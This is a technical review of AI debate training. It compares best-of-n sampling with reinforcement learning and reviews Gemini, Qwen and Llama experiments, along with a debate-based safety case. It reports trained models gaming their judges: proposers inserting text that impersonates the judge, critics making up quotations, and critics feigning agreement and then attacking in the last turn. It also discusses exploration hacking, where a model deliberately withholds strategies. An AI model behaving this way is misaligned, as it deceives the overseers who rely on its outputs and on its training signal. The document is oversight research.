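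With a reliable judge, this rule gives the critic a reason to be honest. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the critic gets 0 for agreeing with a right answer and −1 for attacking it. It gets −1 for agreeing with a wrong answer and 1 for attacking it. In the zero-sum game, the critic earns more by damaging the answer whether or not it is right. But under the other rule, if the judge decides who was wrong, two players who agree on an error lose nothing when the judge misses it. This is close to the collusion that led Irving and colleagues to reject shared rewards. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 called the set-up "a scaffolded grader" and argued that research on oversight needs adversarial debate. The group accepted that its debates are not adversarial and said it wants to train models under both rules.

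These experiments used no training or selection, but an earlier study by two of the same researchers did select arguments. In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako had weaker models, such as GPT-5-mini judged by GPT-5-nano, submit either their first speech or the best of four. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. But on ARC puzzles with a single proposer, selecting speeches raised the GPT-5 judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate and lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. The Qwen models showed a similar difference. On programming problems, selection favoured consultancy by about two points.

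An unselected speech in that study was a single sample, so choosing the best of four did not mean averaging over fewer samples. This makes the study a cleaner test of selection than the step from m = 1 to m = 10 in Arcadia Alignment's tree. Selection helped the judge on the harder task, but both sides selected their speeches, so the gain can't be credited to the critic alone. The answers were also fixed, so the study could not show whether harder selection would have led a proposer to submit more correct ones.

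## How well best-of-n selection predicts reinforcement learning on debate

Arcadia Alignment sampled debates to predict how training a model to win them would change its answers. The prediction assumes that picking the best of a model's outputs resembles training the model to write such outputs more often. Mathematics and experiments support this assumption for one player facing a fixed judge, but the support is much weaker for two players who are both learning.

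### Training as a reweighting of samples

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, since a large drift can damage its other abilities. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes the output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model does. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta D$, where $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

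This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues take as the starting point for their analysis of best-of-n:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is $\pi^*$ because the objective equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

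The ideal trained model produces the same texts as the original model, but with different frequencies. At $\beta$ = 0.1, training multiplies the frequency of an answer that the judge scores 0.9, relative to one scored 0.5, by $e^4$, or about 55. An experimenter could estimate the result of training by sampling answers from the original model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Best-of-n also reweights answers. Let $u$ be an answer's rank, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If every answer is rare, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by $nu^{n-1}$, which equals $n\,e^{(n-1)\ln u}$. This is the optimum above for a reward of $\ln u$ and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. A proposer at Bo(10) therefore behaves like a model trained with $\beta=1/9$ to maximize $\ln u$ instead of the judge's score.

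Best-of-n overstates how much training would change the model's answers when the judge scores them almost equally, and understates it when the judge strongly prefers one. Suppose a model writes ten answers equally often, nine of which score 0.90 and one 0.91. Training on the score at $\beta$ = 0.1 raises the best answer's share from 10% to 10.9%, while Bo(10) raises it to 65%. If the other nine scored 0.1 and the best scored 1.0, training would raise its share to 99.9%, and Bo(10) would still give 65%.

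### How far best-of-n moves from the original model

For rare outputs, the drift follows from the weight $nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\ln u$ under best-of-n is $-1/n$, so

$$D=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 2.05 nats at n = 20. For comparison, a model that gave only the best quarter of its own answers, in their original proportions, would have moved by ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

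Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound, and that the true drift can be far smaller. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make the model always produce the better one, a drift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. The formula is close to exact for long programs or proofs, where the model almost never writes the same text twice.

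A small drift can greatly improve accuracy. A model that solves a question 30% of the time would need to drift only ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, to give only its correct answers. At a success rate of 1%, it would need to drift 4.6 nats, as much as best-of-n does with about 270 samples. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the drift, and is roughly $e^{D+1}$ for a drift of $D$.

### One player against a fixed reward

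Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on the same reward. They needed to know the true quality of many outputs, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to match its preferences. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

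With both methods, true quality rose and then fell while the imitation's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the drift, the true reward fitted the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}=d(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta'\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are constants fitted for each method. $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta'$ how quickly the exploitation of errors eats into it. They chose the first curve from data up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This is a good sign for sampling, because the early part of the curve contained information about the later decline.

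Reinforcement learning drifted much further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did before reaching a similar gain or decline. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, and its drift grows with ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a penalty the drift grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that drift is unrelated to the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. A training run that has drifted 1.40 nats is therefore not equivalent to Bo(10), even though Bo(10) has the same KL divergence.

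Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the imitation. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher score than best-of-n to reach the same true quality, but its true quality peaked higher. For a single player, an experimenter could therefore match a best-of-n result to the reinforcement learning step with the same average judge score and expect a similar pattern, though not identical numbers.

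The experiment also limits how literally to take the reweighting formula. Most of the training runs had no penalty for drift. Adding one did not measurably improve true quality at a given amount of drift, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues also used models from the GPT-3 family, which they considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

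### Why a second player changes the problem

With one player, an answer's reward never changes. With two, it depends on what the critic has learned. If each side has its own weights and its own price of drift, the ideal trained critic writes critiques with probability

$$\pi_C(c\mid a)\propto\pi_{0}(c\mid a)\,e^{-J(a,c)/\beta_C},$$

and the ideal trained proposer writes answers with probability

$$\pi_P(a)\propto\pi_{0}(a)\,e^{V(a)/\beta_P},\qquad V(a)=\sum_c\pi_C(c\mid a)J(a,c).$$

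An experimenter can solve these equations in the same order as the nested best-of-n calculation, starting with the critic. In the earlier three-answer example, A is correct and B is a persuasive wrong answer that only one of its critiques exposes. If the model initially writes all three answers equally often, training only the proposer, at $\beta_P$ = 0.2, raises proposer accuracy from 33% to 44%. Training the critic as well, at $\beta_C$ = 0.2, raises it to 74%, and 92% of the critic's responses to B are then the critique that exposes it.

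A two-player optimum exists, and a sampled tree can approximate it. But the evidence that training ends up near the optimum comes from the single-player case and doesn't carry over to debate. Gao and colleagues tested optimisation against a fixed reward. In debate, the reward changes as the critic learns, and the critic trains only on answers that the current proposer writes. If the proposer discovers a new kind of wrong answer, it may be rewarded for many steps before the critic learns to refute it.

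How fast the proposer and critic learn relative to each other also matters, because stronger selection by the proposer can raise or lower accuracy depending on the critic's strength. A sampled tree covers every combination of n and m, but a training run passes through only some of them, and the samples can't be used to predict which.

The judge's score is no longer a common measure of progress either, because as the critic improves, the proposer's win rate may fall or stay flat even while its answers get better. Kenton and colleagues faced this problem when measuring how long their players had kept learning, so they had each version of the proposer play critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and vice versa. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of the run and the proposer for about 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that they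 were cycling between strategies.

### What training can reach and a pool cannot

Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely as before, so a text with a probability of one in a million remains very rare at n = 20. Reinforcement learning can make such a text common in stages. Suppose a critique fools the judge if it combines a bold tone, an invented quotation and an accusation of bad faith, and each feature appears independently in 1% of the original model's critiques. A pool of 50 critiques then has about a 39% chance of containing a given feature, but almost no chance of containing a critique with all three, which appears once in a million. If each feature raises the critic's reward a little on its own, training can make each of them appear half the time, and one critique in eight will then contain all three.

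Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, because the same weights produce all the answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the judge accept anything. With pools of 50 answers, the phrase appears on about 5% of questions, and selection can favor it only on those questions. A training run that samples eight answers to each of 1,000 questions produces the phrase about eight times in one pass. Each time, the update makes the phrase more likely on all questions, so it appears more often in the next pass.

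Kenton and colleagues observed a habit of this kind in their single-player runs, where the proposer began to insert text posing as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text 30% of the way through training, and almost all did at 60%. The proposer also declared some problems flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

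Tricks that work on the judge may even carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. In another experiment, with only 20% of the training questions, a model trained on the true answers did clearly worse on new questions than on its training questions. The gap was much smaller for a model trained with the judge's reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar on all questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few questions that allow judge hacking could affect the model's behaviour on all questions. Best-of-n can't show this effect because it treats each question separately.

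The starting prompt also matters more for best-of-n selection, because it determines which texts go into the pool, while training can override it. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. Both groups learned the same adversarial behaviour because both were rewarded more when the judge rejected the answer. Proposers told to give wrong answers started with very low accuracy but reached about the same peak as the others, since solving the problem was the easier way to win. Best-of-n selection on these proposers' initial outputs would have had few correct answers to choose from.

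### What debate training did to Gemini models

Kenton and colleagues' main experiment used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers a program can check. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 66% of them by itself. The players began slightly below that level and soon exceeded it. They could reason privately before writing the text that the judge and the opponent saw.

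| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's score after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between the single-player baseline and training on the true answers. That percentage is uncertain because the figure for training on the true answers comes from a single run. The baseline pools three runs that differ only in random seed, and the debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

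The critic's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined. With a critic, both took much longer to decline. This matters because developers who use debate on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop.

Slower learning may explain part of this stability. Debate needed a learning rate four times lower to stay stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A proposer that learns more slowly takes longer to discover how to fool the judge. A single-player run with the same learning rate and amount of data per step would separate this effect from the critic's. It is harder for slower learning alone to explain the higher peak, or why the judge's performance stayed up even after the players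 seemed to have stopped improving.

The trained critics learned partly useful behaviour. They pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or not justified, which convinced the judge. They also quibbled over ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, which won some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. They often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

This balance depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every question, because the judge favoured long texts. The limits prevented this. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and still sometimes dominated the game, but proposer accuracy stayed stable.

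Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, accuracy and judge performance were best with a critique and a rebuttal, worse with a critique alone, and worst without a critic. Accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly the same as with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Although the proposers' first answers still improved, the players' later arguments got worse. Critics made up quotations and errors, and proposers responded with capital letters and accusations.

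### Critics that learned to attack everything

A concurrent project in 2026 trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. It compared a proposer without a critic, a two-turn debate, a four-turn debate in which the critic spoke last, and training on the true answers. Accuracy rose in all four. Both forms of debate finished between the proposer without a critic and training on the true answers, as the experimenters had expected.

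Meanwhile, the judge became less reliable. In the four-turn game, its agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, calling it, for instance, incomplete or insufficient as a proof. In the four-turn game, the critic first said the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

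Accuracy probably kept rising because right answers still scored slightly higher than wrong ones. But the project's main measure, proposer accuracy, did not reveal that the critic was misleading the judge, and an experimenter who looked only at proposer accuracy in sampled debates could also miss this.

The results come from one random seed, and the experimenters had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's. When they replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the Qwen model, the four training methods no longer differed clearly, because the Qwen judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct answers as the four-turn run went on, but the increase was slower and smaller than with the Llama judge.

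Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen players had nearly mastered the dataset before training began. They think this is why the experimenters limited the players' reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini players still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. The Gemini critics also had a strict word limit and never spoke last after a rebuttal. Either restriction could have prevented the tactics that the Qwen critics learned.

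### A run in which the players hardly moved

Training can also fail because the players learn almost nothing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one that it expects the estimator to have judged wrongly, and the debate continues from there until a claim is simple enough to check.

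The questions came from the QuALITY dataset. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final claims by majority vote, and the estimator learned from every round of debates to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts. The prover was trained with reinforcement learning only every fifth round, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

After up to 100 rounds, the prover's drift was still almost zero and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate after training, the smaller claims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to one half.

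Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, in which a game can reward honesty in equilibrium without giving the players a signal from which they can learn to be honest. That is plausible, but they also write in their abstract that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, and a prover that barely changed can't have learned much of a strategy. A player with almost no drift is in effect still at n = 1, so the run can't show where strong optimisation would lead.

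They list several practical reasons for the failure, including small models, shallow debates, unreliable verdicts and no reward for splitting a claim sensibly. The prover also received little training, with about 20 updates in 100 rounds. The result is a reason for caution when using best-of-n to forecast reinforcement learning, because selection always finds the best text in the pool, while a learning algorithm may fail to learn from the same rewards if they are too noisy.

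### Sampled predictions beside the trained results

The table compares Arcadia Alignment's sampled debates with the two projects in which training changed the players.

| | Sampled, Arcadia Alignment | Trained, Kenton and colleagues | Trained, Qwen project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose on puzzles, fell on programs | Rose, then fell | Rose, but less than with a critic and the Llama judge |
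| Effect of adding a critic | Stopped judge hacking on programs and proofs | Higher peak, which then held | Higher accuracy with the Llama judge, no clear effect with the Qwen judge |
| Effect of optimising the critic | None that the experiment could detect | A frozen critic did no better than none | Critics learned attacks that misled the judge |
| Effect of a rebuttal | Helped on programs and puzzles, hurt on proofs | Helped a weakened judge, not the standard one | Not separable from the critic's final turn |

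In all three, a critic can improve the proposer's answers when the judge is weak. This is more convincing because the tasks, models and methods differ. The results on rebuttals are also compatible, since Arcadia Alignment's judge had to answer in one word, which makes it more like the weakened Gemini judge than the standard one.

The best-of-n and reinforcement learning results differ on whether the critic needs to improve. Selecting critiques made no detectable difference in the sampled debates. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training against a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than training without one. They conclude that the critic has to learn along with the proposer.

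Both results could be right. At Bo(20), the proposer's answer is chosen from only twenty samples, which may not include one that an ordinary critic can't refute. Reinforcement learning has thousands of steps in which to exploit the weaknesses of a critic that never changes. The frozen-critic runs fit Arcadia Alignment's suspicion that stronger critics start to help once the proposer is optimized more heavily. But those runs were preliminary, and the frozen critics were separate models that may have been worse at criticism or less suited to the task.

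The samples most clearly failed to predict the critics' drift into judge hacking. Arcadia Alignment's critics sometimes won with damning but empty critiques, but those results gave no reason to expect critics that win almost every debate by writing at length, or that pretend to agree and then attack in the last turn. Such habits take many training updates to develop, and the second also requires a turn that the sampled games didn't have.

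The experiments differ in so many ways that a disagreement between them doesn't show that best-of-n predicts reinforcement learning poorly. The Gemini players, for instance, reasoned privately and worked on different tasks with a different judge. No experiment published by early October 2026 appears to have predicted the outcome of a debate training run from samples and then carried out that run with the same questions, players and judge.

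The nearest precedents are Radhakrishnan's project and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Radhakrishnan's project used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The second project trained its debaters with a version of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Both projects assigned each side its answer, so the proposer could not learn to choose better answers.

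A direct test would start by sampling a tree of answers and critiques from the players just before training and using it to predict accuracy for many values of n and m. During training, the experimenter would measure the actual accuracy and each side's win rate against the other side's original version. The two win rates would show how much stronger each player had become, and therefore which n and m to compare with each stage of the run. If accuracy departed from the prediction, new samples from the partly trained players could show whether new kinds of text were responsible.

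### The exploration that a safety case needs

Developers may one day want to use debate training as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sketches one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. One of its main claims is that training has brought both players close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by switching to any other way of playing. Good play on a few questions would not establish this claim, because the equilibrium concerns the players' behaviour across all debates.

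A training curve that has levelled off doesn't establish this, because it may show only that neither player can improve by small changes. The players could also be exploration hacking, meaning they avoid certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never use a type of argument that would expose its own kind of dishonesty. The safety case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the players aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried.

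*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee that a trained model isn't holding back, and lists best-of-n among several early ideas. A developer would draw many samples from a trusted model and measure the reward of the best ones. A model with more training should do at least as well. For example, if the best of 100 critiques from a trusted model lowers the average judge score to 0.45, but the trained critic only lowers it to 0.55, the developer would have reason to suspect that the trained critic is holding back.

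Passing this test would prove much less. If the trained critic lowered the score to 0.40, it would beat the trusted model, but it might still be able to write critiques that lower the score to 0.10. Best-of-n gives a lower limit on what the players should achieve, but an exploration guarantee needs an upper limit on what they have missed. The trusted model is also likely to be weaker, so the strategies it can't find are the ones a developer would most want to know about.

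Samples from the trained model itself have a different weakness. If an argument never appears in 50 critiques, the developer can't tell whether the model can't write it, rarely writes it, or deliberately withholds it. More samples would help find a rare argument, but not one the model always withholds.

The other ideas in the safety case sketch go beyond sampling. A developer could hold the proposer fixed, keep training the critic, and check whether the proposer's reward drops. The developer could also train a second model to predict the gains from further exploration, or study the players' internal workings. Kenton and colleagues took a first step in this direction by arranging matches between earlier and later versions of their players, but all those versions come from one training run and may have missed the same strategies.

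More exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right things, as the safety case sketch also notes. In the preliminary Gemini runs without a word limit, the highly rewarded strategy that the critic found was to write longer critiques.
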